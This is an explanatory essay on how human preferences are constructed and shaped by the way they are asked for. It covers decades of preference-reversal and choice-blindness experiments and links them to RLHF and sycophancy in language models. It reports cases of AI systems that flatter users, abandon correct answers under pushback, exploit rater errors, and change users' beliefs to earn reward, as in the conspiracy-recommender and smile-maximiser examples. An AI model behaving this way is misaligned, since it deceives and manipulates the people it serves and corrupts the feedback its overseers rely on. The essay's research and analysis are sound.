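# Constructed and manipulable preferences: the early warnings and their return as sycophancy in language models

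## What learning from human preferences assumes about people

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that takes its goal from people's choices rather than from a hand-written formula. People choose between options, and an algorithm fits numerical scores that would account for their choices. Recommender systems, which select videos, posts or products for each user, learn from clicks and watch time. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use people's judgments of written answers. These assistants run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The best-known method for training such a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

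Every method that learns from human preferences assumes something about what a choice is. The usual assumption is that people have preferences, that their choices reveal them, and that the system recording the choices does not affect them. Three groups of researchers challenged parts of this view, mostly before language models were involved. Psychologists who study decisions found that how a question is asked can shape the answer. Critics of recommender systems argued that those systems alter the tastes they are supposed to serve. Theorists of learning agents worked out that a machine that learns from a person may score better by influencing that person. Later, researchers noticed that language models trained on human judgments often agreed with users who were wrong, and called this sycophancy. How far the earlier warnings anticipated it depends on exactly what RLHF assumes.

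### From choices to a trained model

Comparisons are useful where no answer key exists. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking two assistants for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem can be correct in the way that an answer to "Who is president of the United States?" can be. A reader can still say which one they like more, and judging two answers is far easier than writing a good one. Getting a person to express a preference, whether by a choice, a price, a rating or a click, is called elicitation.

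A single choice of tea over coffee ranks tea above coffee but doesn't show by how much. Repeated choices give more information because people are inconsistent. Someone who takes tea nine mornings out of ten seems to care more about the difference than someone who takes it six mornings out of ten. Statistical models of choice use this inconsistency to score the options, placing the scores further apart when the choices are more lopsided.

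RLHF applies the idea to written answers. Developers start with a raw language model, which only continues the text it is given, and train it on well-made examples until it answers questions. Lambert counts this preparation as a separate step. Developers then use human judgements in three further steps.

First, a rater, also called an annotator or labeller, reads a prompt and two model answers to it and marks the better one. These judgements become training data. Some early projects also offered an eight-point scale for how much better the answer was, though the training still used only which answer the rater preferred. As Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong, in which case raters choose the less bad one. He credits the researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, since people may favour answers that flatter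 their own way of putting things.

Next, developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. It is usually a copy of the language model, altered to output a single number for any prompt and answer.

Finally, they train the language model towards high scores. The model generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the aim as the expected reward minus 1/β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. A larger β reduces the penalty for drifting, so the model moves further towards whatever scores well. Developers can also apply this optimisation pressure without any training, by drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and the pressure then grows with N. At this stage the reward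 model replaces the raters and scores answers that none of them has read.

RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics, which requires no rater's opinion. Other language models supply many of the comparisons that people once made. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories nevertheless treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders do not know what mix they use.

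### The formula, and what it leaves out

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If one writes each strength as exp(r), where r is the item's reward score, and divides top and bottom by exp(r(A)), the result is

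P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that a rater chooses A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A's score is 1 higher, and about 88% when it is 2 higher. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these predictions, so a reward of 3 is good or bad only relative to other scores.

The formula can also be inverted to give the gap as ln(P/(1 − P)). Suppose a user's question contains a mistaken belief, and raters choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 60% of the time. Fitting finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which here means maximising 0.6 ln P + 0.4 ln(1 − P). The maximum is at P = 0.6, so the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, in favour of agreement. A real reward model fits many pairs at once and will only approximate this.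 The gap is modest but consistent in direction, and later mathematical work examines how training enlarges it.

The gap between the scores doesn't show why the raters chose as they did. If sixty raters in a hundred prefer the agreeing answer, the gap is 0.405 whether they thought that answer was true or knew it was false and found it kinder. Each score also depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it leaves out how the rater was asked, what the rater had read an hour before, and whether earlier conversations with the model had changed the rater's mind.

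### Three assumptions about the person

Those missing terms amount to assumptions, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call an implicit measurement model. It assumes that each person has a preference about the answer, that the rating task captures it, and that combining many raters recovers the true signal when they disagree. The last assumption concerns differences between people and has its own literature. Within a single person, the preference has to exist before the question, the question must not change it, and the learner (the system that trains on the answers) must not be able to change it either.

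Decision researchers challenged the idea that people already have a preference before they are asked for one. They argued that people often form "constructed preferences" from whatever cues are present when they answer, instead of retrieving a preference from memory. The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistent choices, but it doesn't account for constructed preferences because it treats each choice as a noisy reading of a strength that the item already has.

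The same researchers challenged the assumption that asking people about their preferences doesn't affect the answer. If a question only reveals an existing preference, equivalent ways of asking should rank the options in the same order, a principle known as procedure invariance. This principle fails in preference reversals, where people choose one option over another and then rate the rejected option higher. Lambert raises a similar worry about raters, whose standards may shift as they label successive examples, while the training procedure treats every judgement as independent.

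The other two groups, the critics of recommender systems and the theorists of learning agents, attacked the assumption that the learner has no influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the recommender case. The system's reward at each moment is usually an engagement signal, such as a click, from the user as they are after everything the system has already shown them. The system is therefore rewarded for changing the user in ways that lead to more clicks. In their worked example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. Over any run of more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is always to expose him.

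Ghafouri and colleagues grant that the assumptions hold well enough when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, have stable views about it, and work with an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions, such as a summary that covers the article against one that covers half of it. A constructed answer can still be informative. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, one can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A and train on it. But it is hard to know what the other 25% depends on. It might be a legitimate consideration that came to mind only on some days, or the order in which the answers appeared, and the formula treats both the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues expect these problems mostly in judgements about values, harm and politics, where raters are least likely to arrive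 with a settled view.

### Sycophancy and warranted agreement

Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model for the answer, and the model replies 5. If the user had said 6 and the model had replied 6, the agreement would be warranted. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use pairs like these in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, and they count a case only if the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally. Without that check, they would count errors caused by ignorance as sycophancy.

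Warranted and sycophantic agreement look alike from outside, since in both the model repeats the user's number. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that they differ in the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For each behaviour, they computed the average difference in activations between cases with and without it, which gives a direction. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the directions for warranted and sycophantic agreement almost coincided (a cosine similarity of about 0.99), but by layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (about 0.07). Adding the sycophantic direction to the activations raised agreement with false claims and left agreement with true ones largely unchanged. Praise of the user had its own direction. The main tests used simple sums and facts, so they do not show how the behaviours divide in advice or politics, but they are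 evidence against the idea that sycophancy is just a stronger form of a general tendency to agree.

Sycophancy is harder to identify in most conversations than in subtraction. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has given a cue, such as a belief, a self-description or some pushback; the reply moves towards that cue; and the move makes the reply less accurate, weakens its scrutiny of the user's premise, or leaves out a correction the user needed. Sympathy for someone's distress can meet the first two conditions without the third, as can a change of answer after the user brings new evidence. An example in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) meets all three. An assistant correctly names China as the largest rice producer of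 2020, then apologises and switches to India when the user doubts the answer without giving a reason.

Researchers disagree on how to define sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues restrict it to endorsing a false stance that the user has signalled, which is easy to measure by giving a model prompts that convey a false belief and counting how often it goes along. Li and colleagues do not require a factual error, so unearned praise and convenient omissions can also qualify. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom called sycophancy a significant problem in current systems. The experts largely agreed that flattery counts but were split over softened feedback and a deferential tone. The definition also affects measurement. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models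 give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least on one that looks at validation and framing in open-ended advice. In ordinary English a sycophant also has a motive, usually personal advantage, but Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs because most experiments cannot observe intent.

### Three ways feedback can go wrong

An agreeing answer can win a comparison for quite different reasons, and the 60/40 split above is compatible with any of them.

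Some raters may be biased towards answers that take their side. Their ratings accurately reflect that preference, and the reward model learns it accurately too. According to Shapira and colleagues, this bias is the source of sycophantic reward, because if raters favour answers that affirm the user's stance, the fitted scores will favour agreement. This case can satisfy all three assumptions. A rater may have liked agreement long before being asked, and the question and the model may not have changed that preference. Sycophancy alone is therefore not evidence that preferences are constructed or that a system has manipulated anyone.

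Alternatively, the model's training may exploit the mistakes of a rater who wants the correct answer but fails to recognise it. Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that confirmed a user's error to one that corrected it. Feedback gaming means earning better feedback through a rater's errors or weaknesses instead of through better work. It requires no intention, because training towards high scores favours whatever raters fail to catch. In principle, researchers could distinguish this rater from the biased one by revealing the truth and asking again, since a rater who was fooled will switch but one who simply enjoys agreement may not.

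The remaining possibility is that the system changes the rater's views. In feedback influence, the source of the feedback comes to believe, want or report something different, and the scores improve as a result. Bob the conspiracy theorist is the pure case. Asking him again does not help, because he now sincerely approves. One would have to compare his verdict with the one he gave before the system influenced him, and then decide which verdict to trust. Carroll and colleagues show that this decision cannot be made from the mathematics alone. When they keep the structure of the example but change the story around it, the same influence can look desirable, much as a pupil's later gratitude can vindicate lessons the pupil resented.

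## 1968 to 2014: experiments in which the question shaped the preference

In 1968 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reported experiments on simple gambles, such as a 0.3 chance of winning $16 and a 0.7 chance of losing $4. They asked some questions about liking (how attractive is this gamble, and which of these two would you rather play?) and others about money (what is the most you would pay to play it, and what is the least you would take for your ticket?). *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic's 1995 review, reports that the questions produced different rankings, because ratings and choices mostly followed the chances of winning and losing, while prices mostly followed the sums of money. If people already had a value for each gamble, they should have ranked the gambles the same way whichever question they were asked.

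Slovic and Lichtenstein thought that people price an attractive gamble by starting from the prize and adjusting down for the risk. The adjustment is rough, so the price stays close to the prize. People choosing between two gambles seem to use a different rule, which gives the prize less weight.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

If that was right, it should be possible to design two gambles so that a person would choose one and put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed this in 1971, and then repeated it on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. This was a typical pair, with chips worth 25 cents each:

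| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| P bet (high probability) | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips |
| $ bet (large prize) | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, so neither choice is a mistake in arithmetic. Each gambler first chose between them and later gave a minimum selling price for each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher. The gamblers' choices therefore barely predicted which bet they would price higher.

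This is a preference reversal, and it violates procedure invariance, the assumption that choosing and pricing reveal the same preference order. It can also cost money. Suppose a woman prefers the P bet but prices the $ bet at 12 chips and the P bet at 8. The experimenter sells her the $ bet for 12 chips, then offers to exchange it for the P bet, and she accepts because she prefers it. He buys the P bet from her for 8 chips. She now has no bet and four fewer chips, and the cycle can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic called such a person a "money pump". Some of their participants persisted in the pattern and kept losing money without ever playing a gamble.

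Economists had good reason to hope that the effect was an artefact, because their theories assume that people rank their options and choose the highest. David Grether and Charles Plott wrote in 1979 that the inconsistency suggested that "no optimization principles of any sort lie behind even the simplest of human choices". They therefore designed a series of experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts that might explain the result. One was that the experimenters had been psychologists, which might have made the participants behave strangely. Grether and Plott offered special incentives, controlled for income and for the order of the questions, let people say they were indifferent, tested whether they were bargaining, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals remained.

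Other researchers tried harder to eliminate preference reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the payoffs in 1982. In the same year, Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant and increased the possible losses, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat, but many remained. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien ran the money pump on inconsistent participants in 1985, and a year later Knez and Smith let people trade the bets in an experimental market. Both teams still observed reversals.

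### Where the inconsistency comes from

A reversal can arise in two ways. A person's preferences might run in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, in which case no price or score could represent them. Or the preferences might be orderly, but the prices the person states might not match their choices.

Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two in 1990 by adding a sum of money to the design. Call the high-probability bet H and the low-probability bet L. Suppose a man chooses H over L but prices L at $12 and H at $8. The experimenters pick a sum between his two prices, say $10, and ask him to choose between that sum and each bet. His two answers show what went wrong:

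| L or $10? | H or $10? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| L | $10 | Circular preferences: H over L, L over $10, $10 over H |
| $10 | $10 | He overpriced L |
| L | H | He underpriced H |
| $10 | H | He overpriced L and underpriced H |

In the first row, his choices agree with his prices, so mispricing does not explain the reversal. In the other rows, one of his choices contradicts a price he stated. Participants reversed at the usual rate of 40% to 50%. Of those reversals, 10% were circular and the other 90% came from failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing of L was the largest source, accounting for nearly two-thirds of the patterns. Bostic, Herrnstein and Luce reached similar conclusions the same year with a somewhat different method.

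The result supports the idea that people can put options in order, since most participants did so consistently when they were only choosing, but it counts against the idea that every method will recover that order. "Overpricing" is a relative term. Slovic points out that it means only that choice and pricing disagree in a particular direction, not that choice shows the true preference and pricing is biased. An experimenter could just as well say that people "underchoose" the bet with the large prize.

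Tversky, Slovic, Kahneman and Dale Griffin explained the overpricing by what they called compatibility, meaning that an attribute of an option counts for more when it matches the form of the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, so when people have to give a price, they pay more attention to the prize and can use it directly. A probability takes an extra mental step to use, so it counts for less. To test this, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky gave participants six pairs of bets. Three pairs had money prizes, and three had prizes such as a dinner for two at a good restaurant or a week's pass to every cinema in town. Reversals fell from 41% with money to 24% with the other prizes, as the hypothesis predicted, but so many remained that compatibility with money cannot be the whole explanation.

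The same idea predicts reversals in choices that don't involve gambling. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When they had to choose, 74% took the earlier payment, yet 75% priced the later one higher, and more than half the participants reversed. Schkade and Johnson used a computer to record how long people looked at each piece of information about a bet. People who reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while people who did not reverse showed little difference.

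In 1988, Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked people to choose between two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. 67% chose the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied a preference. For example, someone who wrote that a $55 million programme would have to cost less to be as good as the other should prefer the other. By this measure, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives. The attribute that people consider most important weighs more when they choose than when they match, which the experimenters called the prominence effect. They suggested that "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give, to oneself and to others, while matching forces people to work out a rate of exchange between money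 and lives.

Raters in RLHF mostly choose between answers rather than score them. None of these experiments asked people to judge written answers, but if the effect carries over, comparing answers will give more weight to their most easily defended quality than scoring them would.

### What the questioner contributes

In 1980 Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein shifted attention from the person answering to the person asking. Their chapter *Knowing What You Want*, which Cambridge University Press reprinted in 1988, is about "labile" values, meaning values that shift easily. They argued that when people do not know what they want, the questions can strongly shape the answers. In such cases a questionnaire is not the neutral tool for turning feelings into data that researchers commonly took it to be. They distinguished three problems. A confusing question adds random error, one that hints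 at the right answer adds systematic error, and one that calls for a definite answer can make a vague opinion look clear and extreme. The last problem is the hardest to notice because it makes the data look better than they should.

*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes a survey, reported by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, about what people considered most important in life. When participants chose from a list, 61.5% picked preparing their children for life. When they answered in their own words, 4.6% said something similar. The list may have suggested the idea, or people answering the open question may have left it out because it seemed too obvious to mention. Either way, a researcher who used only one format would have had no sign that the format affected the answers. In another example, hospital patients reported how often they had a symptom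 on a scale from "never" to "more than twice a month". The scale made the symptom seem rare, so patients who had it felt less satisfied with their health, even though the scale also led them to report it less often.

Asking people a question can also change what they do later. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, compare preferences to memories, which change when a person recalls them. They cite an experiment in which students who said before an election that they intended to vote became more likely to vote, months after the question and without remembering it. In another, a single question about whether people intended to buy a personal computer raised purchases by about a third several months later. Weber and Johnson attribute the effect to memory because people who have forgotten the question cannot be deliberately acting to match their answer. For anyone who collects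 preferences, this is a more serious problem than inaccurate measurement, because the survey slightly changes the person who takes it.

An irrelevant number can also shape a stated preference. In a 1999 experiment, Chapman and Johnson asked students whether they would sell a gamble for more or less than the last four digits of their Social Security number, read as a price. The digits affected the prices the students then set, though the students denied it. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found the same effect with the price of a bottle of wine. Their 2003 paper introduced the term "coherent arbitrariness" for the pattern in which the first price is arbitrary but people keep their later prices in line with it. A set of answers can therefore look like it comes from a stable preference when only the relations between the answers are stable.

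*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes a 1979 experiment in which Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to judge how serious a death was for society, depending on its cause. Participants compared each death to a standard loss and said how many times greater or smaller it was. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other, but the groups gave almost the same multipliers. A death caused by alcohol was rated at 0.91 times the $1,000,000 loss and 0.89 times the $10,000 loss, which puts it at $910,000 or $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.94. People had fairly firm views about which deaths were worse but apparently no view about their dollar value, though Gregory and his colleagues allow that there may be other explanations.

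This kind of arbitrariness would do little harm to a reward model, where only the gaps between scores matter. Preference reversals are worse because they change the order of the options, which comparisons are meant to capture. Still, coherent arbitrariness means that consistent answers are not evidence that a preference existed before the first question.

### Swapping people's choices

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues took a more drastic approach, using a trick from card magic. In an experiment they published in 2005, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces, chose the more attractive face in each pair, and then explained the choice. On some trials the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected. In the great majority of these trials, participants did not notice and explained why they had picked that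 face, sometimes citing details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues found very few differences between these explanations and explanations of real choices. They called the effect choice blindness.

In a later experiment, customers at a supermarket tasting stand compared two jams or two teas. The jars had a concealed chamber, which let the experimenters switch the contents before a second tasting. Customers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even with tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they caught fewer than half.

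People can fail to notice a swap without coming to prefer the swapped option. Psychologists had believed since the 1950s that choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, people rate some objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The gap between the two has usually grown. In 2008 Keith Chen showed that this design can produce a wider gap even if choosing changes nothing. Researchers typically dropped participants whose choice contradicted their first rating, which removed the people whose preference for the chosen object was weak.

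A swapped choice avoids this problem, because the experimenter decides which option the participant believes they chose. Johansson, Hall and their colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces a second time. People picked the same face again 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56% of the time after a swap. The ratings suggest that the swap changed people's preferences, whereas the 56% alone is close to chance and could mean only that the trick had unsettled them. Participants rated the face they believed they had chosen above the one they had actually chosen, both right after the swap and at the end, when they saw the faces one at a time. The team published the experiment in full in 2014. Researchers have since tried the swap on people who rate text written by AI systems.

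A few weeks before the Swedish general election of 2010, an experimenter asked passers-by in Malmö and Lund how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with twelve statements that divided the left and right coalitions, such as one on raising the petrol tax. While they answered, the experimenter filled in a second answer sheet that leaned the other way, then stuck it over the original when taking back the form. Participants noticed only 20% of the altered answers, and many volunteered elaborate arguments for positions they had just rejected. When the experimenter and participant added up the score together, it favoured the opposite coalition for 91% of participants.

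When asked again how they would vote, 10% of participants had switched from one coalition to the other. Another 22% had gone from a clear preference to being undecided, and 10% still favored their original coalition but were clearly less sure. Political scientists had expected only about 10% of the electorate to be undecided at that stage of the campaign. Nobody had tried to persuade these people of anything. But they gave their second answer within minutes of the first, and the experiment did not track how they actually voted. Johansson and colleagues note that such effects might disappear once other influences compete with them.

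Even a well-meaning questioner can get contradictory answers, as the gamblers in Las Vegas showed when they answered two honest questions. The Malmö result depended on deception. Voters there received false information about their own past answers, and some revised their views to fit it. Looking back after 25 years, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, allowed for both cases. In their account, people work out specific preferences from more basic values, using whatever cues the world provides, and the world "might be indifferent, helpful, or manipulative". They named advertisers, politicians and pundits among those who would like people to convince themselves that they want something.

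### The case for preferences that are already there

Economists eventually eliminated the reversals. Chu and Chu in 1990, and Cox and Grether in 1994, did so in market settings where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Plott, Grether's former co-author, drew a broader conclusion in 1996, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have coherent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they find out what those preferences are, so a one-off questionnaire is given too early to measure them.

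The market experiments of Chu and Chu and of Cox and Grether are strong evidence that preference reversals are not a fixed feature of human choice, but weaker evidence that markets help people discover preferences they already had. A person who loses money every time her prices and choices disagree will learn to make them agree, but she can do so by changing either one, so her final consistency does not show that she began with the same order of preferences. Weber and Johnson also report, citing Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, that anchoring persisted despite experience, market feedback and rewards for accuracy, so methods that reduce reversals need not work for every effect.

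Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argued that preferences are sometimes constructed and sometimes stable. A man buying his first baby stroller does not know whether he wants a heavy one, which may be steadier, or a light one, which is easier to steer. A mother who has owned a heavy one knows what she wants. To watch preferences become stable, they used unpleasant noises, which nobody had experience of choosing between. Each noise had a loudness, a length and a number of points that participants could earn by listening and exchange for money. The 84 students began with 20 trials of one of four kinds. Some only read descriptions of noises, some read the descriptions and heard the noises, some made easy choices in which one option was plainly worse, and some made hard choices that forced them to trade money against annoyance. Everyone then compared the same new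 set of noises. Preferences developed and settled fastest among the students who had made the hard choices. In two further studies, making a choice at all and making repeated choices also made preferences more stable.

This supports the economists' point that someone with experience of a kind of decision can have preferences worth measuring. But it is hard to say that the students discovered an existing preference about these noises. They surely disliked loud noise beforehand, but they had no rate of exchange between loudness, seconds and points, and they seem to have built one by using it. Gregory and his colleagues similarly describe a continuum. Groceries are at one end, because people have bought them so often that a price represents their preference well. Cars and homes are further along, and wilderness and endangered species are at the far end, where people may care a great deal without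 having any corresponding sum of money in mind.

Another objection is that people do construct preferences, but the effects don't last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a cubicle or a long commute, on a scale from −5 to +5. The students then chose between two imaginary offers. One paid $800 above the industry average but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute. The other paid $600 below average but came with a private office and an 18-minute commute. After choosing, students rated the features of the chosen job more favourably than before, and those of the rejected job less favourably. A week later, the experimenters told them that both companies had moved out of the state and asked them to rate the features again. The ratings had returned to about their original levels.

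A second experiment with 82 students and two pairs of jobs shortened the wait to between 10 and 15 minutes. The shift had already faded in three of the four groups, but not among students who had chosen the better-paid job in the first pair. The shifts strengthened the preferences people had stated at the start and never reversed them. Simon and colleagues see this as sensible because rating the option they are leaning towards more highly lets people make a difficult decision, and the effect then fades and leaves them free for the next one.

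With 28 participants, a failure to find a difference after a week does not prove that the ratings had fully recovered. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the students had nothing real at stake, and they expect shifts to last longer when the situation is new to someone or when a person keeps returning to a decision. A bigger question is why these shifts faded within minutes when computer purchases rose months after a survey. One plausible explanation is that a student who no longer has a job offer to consider has no use for a more favourable view of cubicles, whereas someone who believes they have already chosen a face, or has said they will buy a computer, may want to stay consistent with that.

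In 2008 the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson took the objection further, arguing that people have inherent preferences, dispositions to like some things and not others that do not depend on how anyone asks. Framing and context do influence answers, he wrote, but the resulting preferences "often leave no trace" on later decisions. That fits the job ratings but not the voting and purchase studies, and Johansson and colleagues regard the matter as open. Slovic, on the other side, claimed only that people construct preferences about options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, surgical treatments and environments. Both positions can be true of the same person, who may have a settled preference between tea and coffee after a lifetime of choosing but have to construct one when first asked to compare two wetlands.

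### Building values on purpose

The comparison between wetlands had practical stakes. Economists had for about 25 years used contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for a change that no market sells, such as cleaner water. In 1989 a US appeals court put values stated in surveys on an equal footing with values inferred from behaviour in assessing damage to natural resources, so survey answers could help determine what a polluter owed.

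Gregory and his colleagues thought these surveys asked people to report values that did not exist. Residents of Toronto, for example, were willing to pay almost as much to save the fishing in the lakes of one small part of Ontario as to save it in the whole province. People also demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, although economic theory predicts a small difference. In one study by Irwin and colleagues, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer and then put a higher price on the computer. Gregory and his colleagues argued that since surveys would construct values anyway, their designers should do it deliberately, working "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there", but as architects.

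In practice this meant asking for the parts before the whole. Their preferred tool was multi-attribute utility theory, a method that breaks a decision into the things that matter to a person, has them weigh each one, and combines the results. Asked for a single figure, people tend to use fewer considerations than they believe they are using. Simple sums of the separate judgements, by contrast, have predicted known totals well. Gregory and colleagues set criteria for the process as well, including these:

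- The procedure should cover the different kinds of value people attach to something, such as scientific, aesthetic, religious and recreational value. Designers should find out beforehand which ones matter to the people they will ask.
- It should keep refusals to a minimum. In one study, 35% of respondents declined to name a sum for cleaner air or offered nothing, despite saying elsewhere that they valued it strongly. Asking what the improvement is worth, and not what the person would pay, might avoid this.
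- It should exclude what is irrelevant to the purpose. People may demand more for a habitat if a company they detest has damaged it, even where the law does not count blame towards the value of the habitat.

The obvious weakness is that the architect of a person's preferences has a lot of influence over them. Slovic recognised that, with no market price to compare against and no prior value to uncover, the result can be defended only by the quality of the process. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw the same difficulty in medicine. A doctor who lays out the options and leaves the decision to the patient appears to respect the patient's preferences. But if the patient forms those preferences during the conversation, the doctor is helping to form them, and has to do so consciously and without dominating the patient. MacLean offered no simple rules for this.

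*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) extended the architectural comparison by proposing a "building code" for elicitation, which describes the faults that can occur while someone is constructing a preference and gives guidelines for reducing each of them. One fault arises before any question about value. People "may try to solve the wrong problem" (quoted in Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), working with options and objectives that they would not consider most important on reflection. The remedy is to have people examine their objectives first. *Construal Processes in Preference Assessment*, by Fischhoff, Welch and Frederick in the same journal issue, added a related check, finding out what respondents think the question means. People fill gaps in a short question and ignore parts of a long one, so they may evaluate a different offer from the one intended.

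The code also depends on why someone wants the answer. Payne and his colleagues distinguish design from prediction. A company predicting what shoppers will buy needs the hurried judgement they will make in the shop, including its faults, and helping them to think would only mislead the company. A planner designing something that people will be glad of has reason to want their considered judgement. The two purposes call for different procedures, which may produce different preferences from the same people.

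Following such a code takes time. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an attempt to apply it with two managers of oyster habitats. They first learned the judgement tasks, then practised them on a familiar decision, and only then turned to the environmental problem. Their final weights appeared free of the prominence effect, which is encouraging, but the result comes from only two people.

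## 2001 to 2022: theories of learners that can influence their teachers

Unlike the analysts who questioned the oyster managers, a machine rewarded according to people's answers gains more from some answers than from others. From 2001 onwards, a few researchers, some of them thinking about machines far more capable than any that existed, worked out how such a machine would influence the people teaching it. They began with thought experiments, and by 2020 they had definitions, theorems and small simulations.

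### Rewarding a machine with smiles

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, thought that laws like Isaac Asimov's fictional ones, which forbid robots to harm people, were too ambiguous to control an intelligent machine. Such a machine might search them for loopholes as a lawyer would. He proposed instead giving machines an emotion, an unconditional love of all humans. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then use the result to reward more capable machines, positively when people were happy and negatively when they were not. This broadly resembles RLHF, in that a model fitted to human reactions supplies the reward for a second learner, but Hibbard specified no algorithm.

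He did see some hazards. A machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people. A machine that sought human company might force itself on people who preferred to be alone, so he suggested rewarding it when people wanted to be with it. He expected this to make the machine try to attract people without imposing on them. This safeguard rewards the machine for changing what people want, which critics later objected to in recommender systems.

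Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. He cited a story, whose origin he could never trace, about a US Army neural network that seemed to spot camouflaged tanks but had learned to recognise cloudy weather, because all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days. Hibbard (2006) replied that he had never proposed using networks like the army's. He also argued that a super-intelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not mistake a molecular picture for a smile.

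In his essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replied that recognising smiles more accurately does not settle what should count as a smile. Photographs labelled "smile" or "not a smile" fit a category that includes molecular faces just as well as one that excludes them. He then argued that Hibbard's plan would fail even with a perfect recogniser. While the machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so the plan would appear to work. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

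The molecular faces are an error in the reward model, which better data could in principle correct. With the wired faces, the recogniser measures correctly, but the machine has changed what it measures. One commenter on the essay found the smiley faces wildly implausible and suggested instead a drug in the water supply that makes everyone deeply content. This example comes closer to feedback influence in ordinary systems, because the people would smile sincerely.

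Hibbard revised the proposal more than once. In 2004 he added that expressions of human agreement should reinforce the machine's definition of happiness, and Yudkowsky answered that the machine would then manufacture agreement. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) described the column as mainly a political argument with only an informal description of a technical solution. He and Yudkowsky had identified a danger but gave no way to tell which learning systems were exposed to it.

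### Evidence about values

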